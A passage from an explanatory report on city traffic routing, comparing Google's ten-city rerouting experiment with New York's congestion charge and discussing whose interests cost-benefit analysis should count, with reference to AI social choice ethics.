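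The paper itself warns that if several groups use such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and resources are likely to win. A programmer could fake a convincing traffic jam on their own street, while people on the next street might not even know that an app was sending cars there. The researchers conclude that such tools should be designed for people with less power, but people with more power can also file false traffic reports.

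The best argument in Connor's defense is that he had no other way to make the app take account of his street. In a French town, a resident can ask the mayor to label the street secondary. If that label has some effect, the argument would be harder to make there.

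## Routing for the whole network, and charging for road use

A false crash report makes an app less likely to send drivers down one street. The company that runs the app can adjust its routing across a whole city to steer drivers away from roads where one more car would delay many others. A government can get a similar result with a toll, which gives drivers a reason to travel differently. Google tried adjusting its routing this way in ten American cities, and New York has used such a toll since January 2025.

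### Google's experiment in ten cities

The experiment covered Seattle, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Salt Lake City, Chicago, Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Miami. Google's researchers published the results in Nature Cities in 2026 as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, and Arora and Kreidieh summarized them for the company. In each city the team picked about 100 road segments that had regularly been bottlenecks or carried dense traffic at rush hour. It then made Google Maps penalize those segments more heavily when choosing routes, so that the app preferred alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

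Suppose a driver's usual route takes 20 minutes and includes one of these segments, and another route takes 21. If Google adds a two-minute penalty to the segment, the app treats the usual route as taking 22 minutes and recommends the other one, which is actually a minute slower. If the other route took 23 minutes, the app would still recommend the usual one. As long as the app's forecasts are right, the penalty on the usual route is therefore the most time a driver can lose by being rerouted. Arora and Kreidieh don't give the size of Google's penalties or define a "similar" travel time.

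For six months, Google alternated between days with the changed costs and days with the normal ones. It applied the changes to the whole city at once because drivers share the roads. If Google had diverted a random half of the drivers, the other half would also have had emptier roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed that benefit. Fewer than 2 percent of trips got a different recommendation.

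Driving speeds rose by a median of about 2 percent on the targeted segments. Across all the affected segments, including those that gained traffic, they rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks. A 0.35 percent increase in speed shortens a half-hour trip by about six seconds. No driver would notice that, but a million such trips a day would save about 1,750 hours daily, for very little expense.

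In Atlanta, traffic moved off the central highway and onto a larger number of road segments, mostly around the edge of the region. Each of these segments gained less traffic than the highway lost. In the simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, ordinary navigation apps did the opposite, concentrating traffic on a few main roads.

The environmental claims need more care. Arora and Kreidieh report that the rate of fuel consumption on the targeted segments fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percent, and estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of CO₂ equivalent per city per year. A typical American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so saving 5,000 tonnes would be like removing about 1,100 cars, which isn't many in a city the size of Los Angeles. The estimate is also sensitive to the length of the detours. If 2 percent of trips became 10 percent longer, total driving would rise by 0.2 percent and cancel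 part of the saving. The detours probably added less distance than that, since their travel times were similar, but a lower rate of fuel use on some roads doesn't necessarily mean that the city as a whole burned less fuel.

### The people beside the receiving roads

Google says the benefits went to "navigation users and non-users." By non-users it means drivers without the app, who gain when a bottleneck clears. Its account gives no results for people who live beside the roads that received the traffic.

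Residents had some protection because the app looked for similar types of road, so it should not have sent freeway traffic down country lanes like the one in Newtown. But two main roads of the same type can run past very different places, one past warehouses and the other past flats and a school. Spreading traffic thinly helps drivers, because a few extra cars barely slow a road with room to spare. The benefit to residents is less clear, because those extra cars raise noise far more on a quiet road than on a busy one.

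Some residents must have gained too, since people also live beside Atlanta's central highway. Google could have started to work out whether the gains outweighed the losses. It had calculated the change in traffic on each segment, and a census map would show how many people live near each one.

SFGATE reported in September 2026 that Google declined to say whether it had told the cities or the drivers about the experiment. The case for telling drivers is fairly weak, at least for a detour of a minute. Companies routinely test changes to their products, and announcing the test days could have altered how people drove. Telling the cities would have taken almost no effort. They had a practical reason to want to know, because a traffic engineer testing a turn ban or a new signal plan in those six months would have been counting cars on roads where Google was changing the traffic from day to day.

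### Why the gains could shrink

In Pigou's example, all the drivers take a local street, and congestion makes the trip an hour long, the same as on the highway. Suppose an app moves 2 percent of them to the highway. Their trip still takes an hour, but everyone else's falls to 58.8 minutes, so total driving time drops by nearly 2 percent. Researchers call this Stackelberg routing, in which a planner directs some of the vehicles and anticipates how the rest will respond.

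It works here because every driver the app leaves alone is already on the street and has no reason to move. With ten times as many drivers, the street takes an hour once a tenth of them use it, and the rest take the highway. If the app moves a few cars off the street, the street becomes slightly faster than the highway, and other drivers switch to it until it takes an hour again, so nobody gains. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, note that drivers often change routes in ways that cancel the improvements planners predicted, and that many ignore advice out of habit. They add that self-driving cars often choose routes as selfishly as people do, so automation would not solve this by itself.

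Google's speeds already reflect drivers who noticed a clear road that morning and took it. They are much less likely to reflect induced demand, the extra driving people do when driving gets easier. For example, someone might switch from the train to driving, or accept a job farther away. Streetsblog's *Confirmed* (2026) compares widening a highway to cure congestion with losing weight by "buying bigger pants". The best-known evidence comes from Duranton and Turner, who found in 2011 that driving on interstate highways in American cities rose almost in proportion to the miles of lane.

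People change such habits only if they expect the roads to stay faster. In the experiment, the roads were faster only every other day, and by too little for commuters to notice, so commuters had no reason to change theirs. The 2 percent therefore measures the effect of rerouting when the number of trips stays about the same. A permanent version might produce a smaller gain if it drew new trips. Those trips would still benefit the people who made them, but the bottleneck would fill again, and the side roads would keep the traffic they had gained.

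A toll is less vulnerable to drivers coming back when the road gets faster, because it also raises the price of the trip, so they have to pay for the time they save.

### Sending some drivers the longer way

The system optimum in Pigou's example gives half the drivers a trip twice as long as the other half's. No driver in that example loses time compared with the equilibrium, but on other networks the diverted drivers would lose time. An app that assigned routes this way could also lose users, because a rival app that offered everyone the fast route would look better to each of them.

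Jahn, Möhring and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2005, in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*. Their method minimizes total travel time using only routes that are not much longer than the shortest one for the same trip, with the limit set by the planner. On real road networks, it produced a lower total travel time than letting drivers choose their own routes and was fairer than the pure system optimum.

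Pigou's example of two roads shows how much such a limit slows traffic overall. In this table, a trip on the highway can take at most a given multiple of the street's actual travel time.

| Longest trip allowed, relative to the fastest | Share of drivers on the street | Street | Highway | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal times) | 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 1.2 | 83% | 50 min | 60 min | 51.7 min |
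| 1.5 | 67% | 40 min | 60 min | 46.7 min |
| 2 (system optimum) | 50% | 30 min | 60 min | 45 min |

With a limit of 1.5, drivers get 13.3 of the 15 minutes that the optimum would save on average. The first steps away from equal times bring most of the benefit, so gentle rerouting looks promising. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) reached a similar result with mobile phone traces from the morning peak in five cities. The study simulated a central router that gave varying weight to the common good, and a moderate weight was enough for significant savings.

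The table limits actual travel times, but Jahn and colleagues compared routes by a "normal length" fixed in advance, such as the distance, the travel time on empty roads or the time in user equilibrium. Pigou's street takes no time when empty, so any limit based on empty roads would rule out the highway and leave everyone on the street. In equilibrium both roads take an hour, so even the strictest limit based on equilibrium times would allow the full optimum, with half the drivers taking twice as long as the others. Such a limit ensures only that each driver's route was reasonable before the planner intervened.

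The app could also have drivers take turns. If it sent yesterday's highway drivers down the street today, every regular commuter would average 45 minutes. This would not help someone who drives the route only once, and the company would have to keep a record of each driver's past routes. It also would not help the residents of the street, who would see the same number of cars.

### New York's congestion charge

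Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, no more than once a day. The price applies from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends, and drops to $2.25 overnight. Lorry drivers pay more. The highways along the two rivers are free for drivers who stay on them. The price is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

Passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars instead pay a small charge on each trip, $1.50 for Uber and Lyft. An Uber incurs no charge while it circles without a passenger, although it takes up as much road as a full one. The charge therefore does not replace the limit on empty cruising that a state judge struck down in 2019.

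Cook and colleagues measured the early effects in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), using Google Maps data to compare New York with other American cities. Average speeds inside the zone rose by about 15 percent. Speeds also rose on roads outside the zone that drivers had often used on their way in, which matters to people beyond 60th Street because the charge could easily have pushed traffic onto their roads. Several of the researchers also worked on Google's routing experiment. The toll raised speeds in the zone by several times as much as rerouting did on the segments it targeted, but the toll also kept some cars out of the zone altogether. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the charge, counted about 27 million fewer vehicle entries in the first year, a fall of 11 percent.

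The evidence on pollution is weaker. Researchers at Cornell University reported that fine particles in the zone fell by 22 percent in the first six months. The 11 percent fall in vehicles probably wasn't the only cause, because much of the city's particle pollution comes from buildings, cooking and sources outside the city. Cook and colleagues estimated that vehicles' rates of CO₂ emission fell by only 2 to 3 percent, though CO₂ is a different pollutant and they calculated the figure from vehicle speeds. In August 2026, the policy analyst Charles Komanoff argued on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* pages that the charge was never about air quality, and that a new report from the city's health department should end misplaced concerns about its effect on the region's air.

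Regional averages can't show the effect on the South Bronx, which already had high rates of asthma. The official environmental assessment predicted that some lorries would go through there to avoid Manhattan, and the MTA committed more than $100 million to reducing pollution in the places most at risk. It is rare for an agency to estimate the harm to people on the receiving roads before it acts, and to set money aside for them. Judging whether the money is enough requires measurements of local traffic and air quality, not just average speed.

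### A flat price and a revenue target

The toll that theory recommends would vary by road and by minute with the delay each car causes, but New York's is flat all day. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) calculated how much a city loses by charging a flat toll. Across a range of realistic conditions, the flat toll that raises the most money brought in 80 to 90 percent of what a constantly changing toll could, and left travellers' total costs at most 8 to 25 percent above the minimum. For conditions like New York's, it raised about 97 percent of the maximum revenue and left costs less than 1 percent above the minimum.

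These results make a good case for a price that people can remember. But the model of New York behind them treats the road system as a single pool of traffic that slows down as it fills, without individual streets, and it counts only travellers' costs. A driver who has paid the $9 toll can take any street in the zone, so the toll gives drivers no reason to choose an avenue over a quiet block in Greenwich Village.

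A charge could also vary by street. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from the University of California's transport institute (UC ITS), proposes pricing roads by place and time to reduce the congestion that routing apps have brought to local streets. An app could include each street's charge when comparing routes and show drivers the cheaper one. A charge of a few dollars on Hall Lane at busy times would then have the same effect as Google's penalties, but the town would set the amount. However, somebody would have to record which streets each car used, and many drivers would object to that more than to the charge.

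Raising revenue is a separate goal from shortening trips. New York's law requires the charge to support $15 billion of investment in public transport. *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026) reports that the charge raised $500 million for trains and buses in its first year. Jalota and colleagues found that the flat toll that raises the most money is often identical or nearly identical to the one that costs travellers least.

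This happens in Pigou's example too. A toll worth *t* hours leaves a share 1 − *t* of the drivers on the street, so it raises

*R*(*t*) = *t* × (1 − *t*)

A toll *t* of 1/2 both maximizes revenue and minimizes driving time. But when each unit of traffic does harm of 0.5 to residents, the best toll is 3/4, and revenue there is a quarter lower, at 3/16 instead of 1/4. An agency with a revenue target could therefore minimize driving time and still have a reason to charge too little to protect residents.

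### The attempts to cancel it

In February 2025 the federal transportation department withdrew its approval for the charge, and the MTA sued. Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the department appealed in June, according to Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge's 'breathtaking' rebuke*. The government argued that Liman had no jurisdiction because the case was a contract dispute, and that an agency may change its mind as priorities change. Roderick Hills, a law professor at New York University, told Streetsblog that he knew of no case giving agencies such a general power. The agreement authorizing the charge has no clause that lets the government cancel it at will.

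In July, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a separate challenge from two suburban counties, which had claimed that the toll was discriminatory and restricted motorists' constitutional right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit* (Colon, 2026) describes an October dispute over whether federal lawyers had hidden information from a judge. On 24 November, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that a federal judge had rejected the administration's efforts to end the programme. The toll was still in force at the end of November.

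### Who agrees, who pays and who answers for it

A driver in Manhattan knows the toll and can decide whether the trip is worth it, but a driver whom an app diverts to reduce congestion across the network may not know that a faster route existed. Google could easily fix this by showing both routes and explaining that one takes a minute longer but relieves a crowded road. Google Maps already marks fuel-efficient routes with a leaf and lets the driver choose. Fewer people would take the detour if they had to choose it, though the ten-city experiment suggests that only a few need to take it.

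Residents are not asked individually about network-wide routing or road charges, but they can vote on a toll. Brown and Das write that voters in democracies have repeatedly rejected road pricing as unfair or unnecessary, and they conclude that it is impractical in many cities. Stockholm, however, ran its charge as a seven-month trial in 2006 and then held a referendum, in which a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. Many surrounding municipalities held their own votes and mostly opposed the charge, but the national government went ahead with it anyway. New Jersey drivers are in a similar position in New York, where they pay a toll set by a state government they can't vote for.

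Tolls are harder on poorer drivers. A lawyer can more easily pay $9 to save half an hour than a cleaner can, so a toll tends to give the faster road to people with more money. New York charges drivers from low-income households half price after their first ten trips in a month. Someone who drives in on 21 days then pays $139.50 instead of $189, which is still a lot. But the Community Service Society, a New York anti-poverty group, estimated that only about 2 percent of working residents in poverty outside Manhattan would pay the charge to commute. Far more of them ride the trains and buses that the charge helps fund. Michael Manville, a planning scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Emily Goldman argued in 2018 that free roads are a poor way to help people on low incomes, since rush-hour drivers tend to be better off, and that a city can use toll revenue to compensate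 those who lose from the toll.

Rerouting takes drivers' time instead of their money, and everyone has the same number of minutes in a day. It therefore looks fairer than a road charge, and for a detour of a minute or two it probably is. But it raises no money to compensate drivers who arrive late for hourly jobs or families whose roads have become busier.

New York collected its first toll almost six years after a 2019 law authorized the charge, while Google ran its whole experiment in six months. Because of the delay, the roads stayed jammed and the trains went without the money, but drivers who disliked the plan knew whom to blame. Governor Kathy Hochul postponed it indefinitely in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and brought it back that November at $9 instead of $15. An Atlanta resident whose road got busier on alternate days during the experiment probably didn't know there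 was a decision to complain about.

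## Whose interests a city-scale system should count, and how much

Google's routing experiment made some roads busier, but Google reported no results for the people living beside them. New York's toll agency set money aside for people in that position. The two organizations differed over whose losses to count, and more traffic data would not have settled that disagreement.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides such decisions into standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Baum was writing about AI systems that follow the ethical views of society as a whole, and argued that society has no single overall view for them to discover. The result depends on how the designers handle all three decisions. They can't leave these to the system, because somebody has to choose which people it will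 learn from before it can start learning.

Baum gives the example of a self-driving car, which can travel fast, which suits its occupants, or save energy, which is better for almost everyone else. In one test, energy efficiency varied by 13 percent depending on the car's programming. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, it doesn't count anyone else's interests, even if no one meant to exclude them. Google's researchers did much the same when they inferred routing penalties from app users' recorded trips.

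### Who has standing on a street

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses in money. Economists borrowed the word "standing" from the courts to describe whose gains and losses are counted. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) lists several ways to have standing. People may take part in the decision, or the analyst may count their preferences. If they can't express any, the analyst may count their welfare, or somebody they did not choose may represent them.

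| Group | What a shortcut does to them | How a decision can include them |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the street | Noise, exhaust, danger | They vote in the town and can state their preferences |
| Commuters | Saves them time | The app has their requests and trips, but few vote in the town |
| Pedestrians, including children | Danger, longer waits to cross | Adults can speak for themselves; others must judge children's welfare |
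| People in the next town | Little, until a closure sends them the traffic | Their own council, or the state, can object |
| Future residents | They inherit the traffic | Somebody has to represent them |

A ten-year-old who walks to school along the street has no vote and no trips in the app's records. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and suggests that excluding them may not matter much if their parents have standing. Excluding them could matter a lot on a particular street, because their parents may live elsewhere or be among the drivers.

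It is harder to decide how much to count future residents. Someone who buys a house on a busy street probably pays less for it, so much of the loss falls on whoever owned the house when the traffic rose. But the lower price doesn't compensate a child born there later. Economists also usually give less weight to costs and benefits the further in the future they fall, a practice Parfit rejects in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*. At 5 percent a year, $15 of harm 30 years from now counts as about $3.50. Asking the public for the right rate wouldn't help much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity.

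Economists also disagree about how far standing should extend. *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?* (Zerbe 1991) treats standing as a question of legal rights, so people count if they can go to court. By that test, commuters count in Leonia, since one sued the borough and won. *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* (Trumbull 1990) proposed ignoring borders. Whittington and MacRae objected that this would make the list of costs and benefits endless, according to *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries* (Dobes 2019).

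Even people who clearly have standing may have preferences that an analyst should leave out. *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate question from where to draw the boundary and who counts inside it. A resident may want fewer cars because of the fumes or because they want fewer strangers, and the money value of that wish would look the same in either case.

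Memphis closed one end of a street in a white neighbourhood, where it met a mostly Black one. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), the city wanted to reduce traffic, protect children and cut pollution, much the same reasons towns give today. Black residents, who had to drive around the neighbourhood to reach the city centre, sued. They lost six to three because the majority saw only a minor inconvenience, according to the encyclopedia entry *Memphis v. Greene*. An analysis that credited every preference would have counted any wish to keep Black residents out as a benefit of the closure.

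### Whether residents have a special claim

Residents of quiet streets usually don't own the street in law, though they often speak as though they do. Berkeley put up barriers in 1975 to keep through traffic out of its neighbourhoods, and opponents sued. In *Rumford v. City of Berkeley* (1982), the California Supreme Court quoted an older ruling that a city's streets "belong to the people of the state". As the California Attorney General later summarized the decision, the law let a city close a street to all traffic, but not put up a barrier that stopped only through traffic. The legislature then changed the law to allow such barriers.

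Good moral arguments support the same side. The public pays for the streets, and people who object to outsiders on their own street drive down other people's. Home buyers also know that a public road may get busier. In an earlier case about compensation for changes in traffic flow, the California Supreme Court called lost property value "simply a risk the property owner assumes". Protection may also go to the people with the most influence. Streetsblog LA's *Cities Blocks Off Streets for Rich Neighbors Not for Bike Walk Safety* (2024), an advocacy piece, complained that Los Angeles has commonly closed streets for well-off residents but generally won't do so to protect people walking and cycling.

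The law lets a community favour its residents. Arlington County in Virginia gave them free parking permits and barred commuters from parking on their streets during working hours. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *Arlington County Board v. Richards* (1977), and added that a community may restrict outside traffic to reduce noise and danger. But the ruling only permits such a preference and doesn't show that residents deserve one.

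The best argument for giving residents' interests more weight than drivers' is that residents are exposed to the traffic for much longer. A driver spends two minutes on the street, while a resident may spend sixteen hours a day there. The driver can avoid the street by spending three more minutes on the highway, but the resident would have to move house. Children who play beside the traffic didn't choose to live there. The street's purpose matters too, because a lane with driveways and no pavement was built for a few slow cars, and each extra car does more harm there than on a road with crossings and wide verges. France's label for secondary roads rests on a similar idea.

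People can be exposed to a street's traffic without owning a house there. A pupil who walks there from another neighbourhood is exposed for less time than residents are, and someone who lives in a flat above a main road is usually exposed to far more traffic. In San Jose, California, neighbourhoods that planners class as disadvantaged have 32 percent of the population but carry 40 percent of the miles driven, according to a simulation by Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021) in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*. Residents of a quiet street therefore have a strong claim that planners should count their exposure in full, but so does everyone else who lives beside traffic. This is a weaker claim than a right to keep outsiders away. Berkeley's barriers also divided residents among themselves. Some said they were getting their best sleep in years, while others complained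 that the extra traffic was ruining theirs, according to Berkeley e-Plaque's *Traffic Diverters*.

### How to measure a loss

Economists often measure a resident's loss by what the resident would pay to avoid it. Suppose a shortcut is worth $1,000 a day to drivers. If 60 households on a modest street would each pay $10 a day to be rid of it, their total loss is $600. If 60 households on a richer street would each pay $30, their total is $1,800. By this measure, the benefit to drivers exceeds the residents' loss only on the modest street, even if the traffic disturbs sleep equally on both.

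The analyst could instead ask how much money residents would accept to put up with the traffic. This amount is often much larger than what they would pay to avoid it, partly because it isn't limited by what they can afford. Asking what residents would pay assumes that drivers are entitled to use the street, while asking what they would accept assumes that residents are entitled to quiet. So the analyst can settle the dispute over rights just by choosing which question to ask.

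Drivers' time is easier to price. Planners estimate its value from wages, or from what people pay for a faster trip. If each driver's time counted at that driver's own wage, saving lawyers ten minutes would justify more harm than saving cleaners ten minutes. Using one average rate for everybody avoids this, but pedestrians' time should then count at that rate too. If a shortcut makes 300 people a day wait 20 seconds longer to cross, they lose 100 minutes a day in total, or about $33 at $20 an hour. Planners seldom have the pedestrian counts needed for this calculation.

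Health measures have the advantage of not depending on income, but they can miss losses that fall short of illness. Kuncheria and colleagues counted a school as exposed if a road within 250 metres carried more than 25,000 vehicles a day. By that standard, the 600 drivers whom apps sent down Hall Lane in Connecticut did no harm. The threshold is reasonable for long-term pollution on busy roads, but it doesn't capture the disruption from a morning of heavy traffic on a country lane.

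Officials can also misread a good measurement. In *Deés v. Hungary* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights case, lorries avoiding a motorway toll had filled a street in Alsónémedi. An expert measured 69 decibels outside György Deés's house, where the legal limit was 60. The judges described this as 15 percent over the limit, but nine extra decibels mean about eight times the sound energy.

Surveys can reach people who would never write to the council, if the sample is random and enough of them reply. Otherwise they tend to overrepresent people with spare time and strong opinions. People's answers may also conflict with their behaviour. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied this person's driving would speed, while one that followed their questionnaire answers would save fuel. Similarly, a driver may want apps to protect residential streets and still take the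 shortcut every morning. An app that learns only from trips will record the driver's impatience but not their wish to protect those streets.

Complaints are the easiest measure to collect and probably the worst. Baum likens systems that learn from whoever contacts them to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that a vocal minority of Twitter users taught to be obscene. Most of the people who complained at Englewood's meeting about Leonia's closures lived on one block. That could mean the harm was very local or that the block was well organized, and we can't tell which from the number of speakers.

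Silence is also poor evidence that people are content. In *Kapa and Others v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a family living near Stryków, a town of 3,500 people through which the state had routed motorway traffic. Noise in the town was up to 21 decibels over the legal limit at night. The family had never complained to the local environmental authorities, yet the court found that the state had violated their right to respect for their home.

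Once people know that a measure affects decisions, they have a reason to influence it. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could deliberately shift society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. It would be much easier for a residents' association to flood a complaints line than to shift society's values.

The choice of measure can change which plan looks best, as Kuncheria and colleagues found when they simulated about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. When each driver took the fastest route, residential streets carried 4 percent of the miles driven in San Jose. Minimizing total travel time raised their share to 5 percent, and minimizing total fuel use raised it to 11 percent. The fuel plan also doubled the share of schools exposed to heavy traffic from 9 percent, which a city would miss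 if it judged the plan only by fuel use. The fuel estimates used one average speed for each stretch of road, so they may understate the fuel cars burn while stopping and starting on local streets. Even if the estimates are accurate, the city would need to know about the effect on schools before choosing a plan.

The researchers propose 23 indicators, covering neighbourhoods, safety, mobility, equity and the environment, so that officials can see such trade-offs. They let each city decide how much weight to give each indicator.

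### One shortcut under three rules

Suppose a shortcut saves 1,000 drivers three minutes each per day. Together they save 50 hours, worth $1,000 at $20 an hour. The 60 households on the street each bear harm worth $15 a day, or $900 in all. These numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Drivers' side | Residents' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | $1,000 | $900 | Allow the shortcut |
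| The same, with residents' losses multiplied by 1.5 | $1,000 | $1,350 | Forbid it |
| Make the largest individual loss as small as possible | $1 per driver | $15 per household | Forbid it |

The shortcut passes the plain-sum test only narrowly. If an hour of driving is worth $17 instead of $20, the drivers' gain falls to $850 and the shortcut fails. Weighting residents' losses by more than about 1.11 has the same effect. These differences are well within the error of any of the measures above, so an honest analyst would report that the sum is too close to call.

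The largest-loss rule compares a household that loses $15 if the shortcut stays open with a driver who loses $1 if it closes. The number of people on each side makes no difference, so the rule would forbid the shortcut even if it served a million drivers and harmed one household, unless each driver saved more than 45 minutes. The comparison does depend on what counts as an individual. If three people share each house and split the harm equally, the largest loss is $5, though the rule still forbids the shortcut.

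A fourth possibility is that each driver pays 90 cents and the town passes the money on to the households. The residents would then break even, and each driver would still be 10 cents better off. Economists often defend the plain sum by saying that the winners could compensate the losers, but the shortcut passes the plain sum whether or not anybody pays. Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that decisions of this kind transfer wealth from poorer to richer people whenever the communities that suffer pollution are poorer than the polluters.

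Residents are sometimes compensated for harm from traffic. Hungary's supreme court awarded money to two residents for speeding lorries and the lost value of their houses, according to Transport & Environment's *Money for roadside victims*. But they had to sue, and a court case would cost far more than most households lose when drivers use their street as a shortcut.

### Many small gains against fewer large losses

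The case for adding up small gains is that they are real. A driver who saves three minutes on each of 250 working days saves 12.5 hours a year, which most people would notice if they got it all at once. Refusing to add them also has strange results. One household that disliked the noise could block a bus route used by thousands of people, because no single passenger would lose as much without the route as that household would lose with it.

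The case against adding up the minutes is that nobody experiences the total of 50 hours. A thousand people each gain three minutes, while 60 households get the noise all day. In a well-known example from 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker in a television transmitter room who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however large the audience, because no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as his pain.

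Moderate street noise, unlike an electric shock, is an everyday annoyance, and so is a slightly longer drive. It therefore seems reasonable to add them up, even though a resident's $15 is 15 times a driver's $1. It is much harder to justify adding up three-minute savings until they outweigh a child's death. Yet every town accepts some deaths for convenience when it sets a speed limit above walking pace. One answer is that a speed limit spreads a tiny risk over everyone, most of whom also benefit from faster travel, whereas a shortcut can put most of the danger on one street.

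It therefore matters a good deal whether the same people always lose. Jams tend to form at the same bottlenecks, so an app will keep sending drivers along the same detours. A household on one of those routes bears $3,750 of harm over 250 days and may gain nothing in return. If jams instead moved around the city at random, a person who put up with diverted cars on Monday might save time on someone else's street on Tuesday, and over a year nearly everyone could end up better off.

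### Weights and limits

The weight of 1.5 needs a justification, and economists have one for some cases. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income. If the drivers earn $90,000 and the residents $60,000, each dollar the residents lose should count 1.5 times as much as a dollar the drivers gain, and the shortcut should close. But if the residents earn $135,000, the weight is two-thirds, their loss counts as $600, and the case for the shortcut gets stronger. These distributional weights favor people with low incomes, whether they are the drivers or the residents.

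Income weights make sense only when the original figures depend on income. If the analyst has already given every resident's lost sleep the same value, an income weight corrects for a bias that isn't there. Economists still disagree about whether to use these weights, and *Efficiency without Apology* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) discusses distributional effects as part of that dispute. One objection is that a city can help poor people more effectively by giving them money than by rerouting cars, which is a good argument if the city actually gives them the money.

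Another approach is to give each person a right that no total benefit to others can override, which in routing terms is a constraint rather than a penalty. A town might decide that no household should bear more than $10 of harm a day. If harm rises in proportion to traffic, the street could then take 667 of the 1,000 drivers. Such a limit protects people who would always be outnumbered, and residents can check whether the town is keeping to it.

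The human rights cases come close to this approach. Hungary had built three bypass roads around Alsónémedi, lowered the night speed limit and put up signs against heavy lorries. Its courts thought these measures were enough, since a complete ban on lorries could have hurt other road users too much. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed and found that Deés had borne "a disproportionate individual burden". It awarded him €6,000, which also covered long delays in the Hungarian courts. In the Polish case, the European Court objected that "the State put vehicle users in a privileged position compared with the residents".

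In both cases, the judges did not add up the minutes that drivers had saved. They did look for a fair balance between the individual and the community, so the right to quiet at home is not absolute. Both cases involved long periods of heavy traffic, with noise well above legal limits, so a few hundred cars on some mornings probably wouldn't qualify. But in the Hungarian case, drivers were avoiding a private company's toll, and the court held the state responsible for failing to protect the residents. A government could face a similar claim over traffic that a private app sends through a neighborhood.

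Limits also have problems. Harm just under the limit counts for nothing, however many people suffer it. Rights can also conflict. Baum describes one person who thinks nobody may pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. A system that treats both views as absolute can't satisfy both.

Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects more broadly that the method turns political conflict into quiet office procedure. This is a fair criticism of the plain sum, which looks neutral but gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. It also applies to the alternatives, because somebody chose the 1.5 and the $10 limit on acceptable harm. Publishing these numbers lets people argue about them but doesn't make them less political.

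Voting on each shortcut wouldn't remove the problem. The 1,000 drivers would outvote the 60 households, even if each driver cared very little. With more than two options, a vote may not produce a winner, a problem that Baum traces to the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet. Suppose the residents of three streets, with equal numbers of voters, must decide which street will take the diverted cars. Everyone ranks their own street last. People on Ash Street prefer Birch to Cedar, people on Birch prefer Cedar to Ash, and people on Cedar prefer Ash to Birch. Birch then beats Cedar by two streets to one, Cedar beats Ash, and Ash beats Birch, so the outcome depends on the order in which the council holds the votes.

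### Which government should decide

Each level of government tends to count a different set of people. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 drivers live in the same town as the 60 households. A town that counts only its own people compares a $400 gain to drivers with a $900 loss to households and closes the street. A region that counts everyone compares a $1,000 gain with the same $900 loss and leaves the street open.

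A town could also give outsiders partial weight. Dobes reports anecdotal evidence that the Australian state of New South Wales counts benefits to people from other states at 40 percent. At that weight, the drivers' gain counts as $640, and the town would still close the street. It would keep the street open only if it counted outsiders' benefits at about 83 percent or more. Dobes considers such weights arbitrary, and 40 percent has no obvious justification.

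Australian practice is also inconsistent. Officials told Dobes and colleagues that they counted only their own state's residents. But when they valued a freeway from an airport to a city centre, they counted the time saved by everyone in the vehicles, because they couldn't tell who lived where. So they counted time savings for outsiders on the road but left out harm that projects caused in other states. Routing data could easily produce the same bias, because it includes every driver's delay, wherever the driver lives, but not the noise from traffic.

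Dobes concludes that federal countries should normally count everyone in the nation. A state that ignores the time outsiders would save on a wider highway may build too little, leaving its own drivers stuck in the same jams. The argument is even stronger when a closure moves traffic to the next town. Suppose the 1,000 drivers switch to a street there, lose one of their three minutes, and impose the same $900 of harm on 60 other households. The town that closed its street gains $900 and loses $133 of its own drivers' time. The region as a whole loses $333 of drivers' time, with no offsetting gain because the $900 of harm has only moved to the next town.

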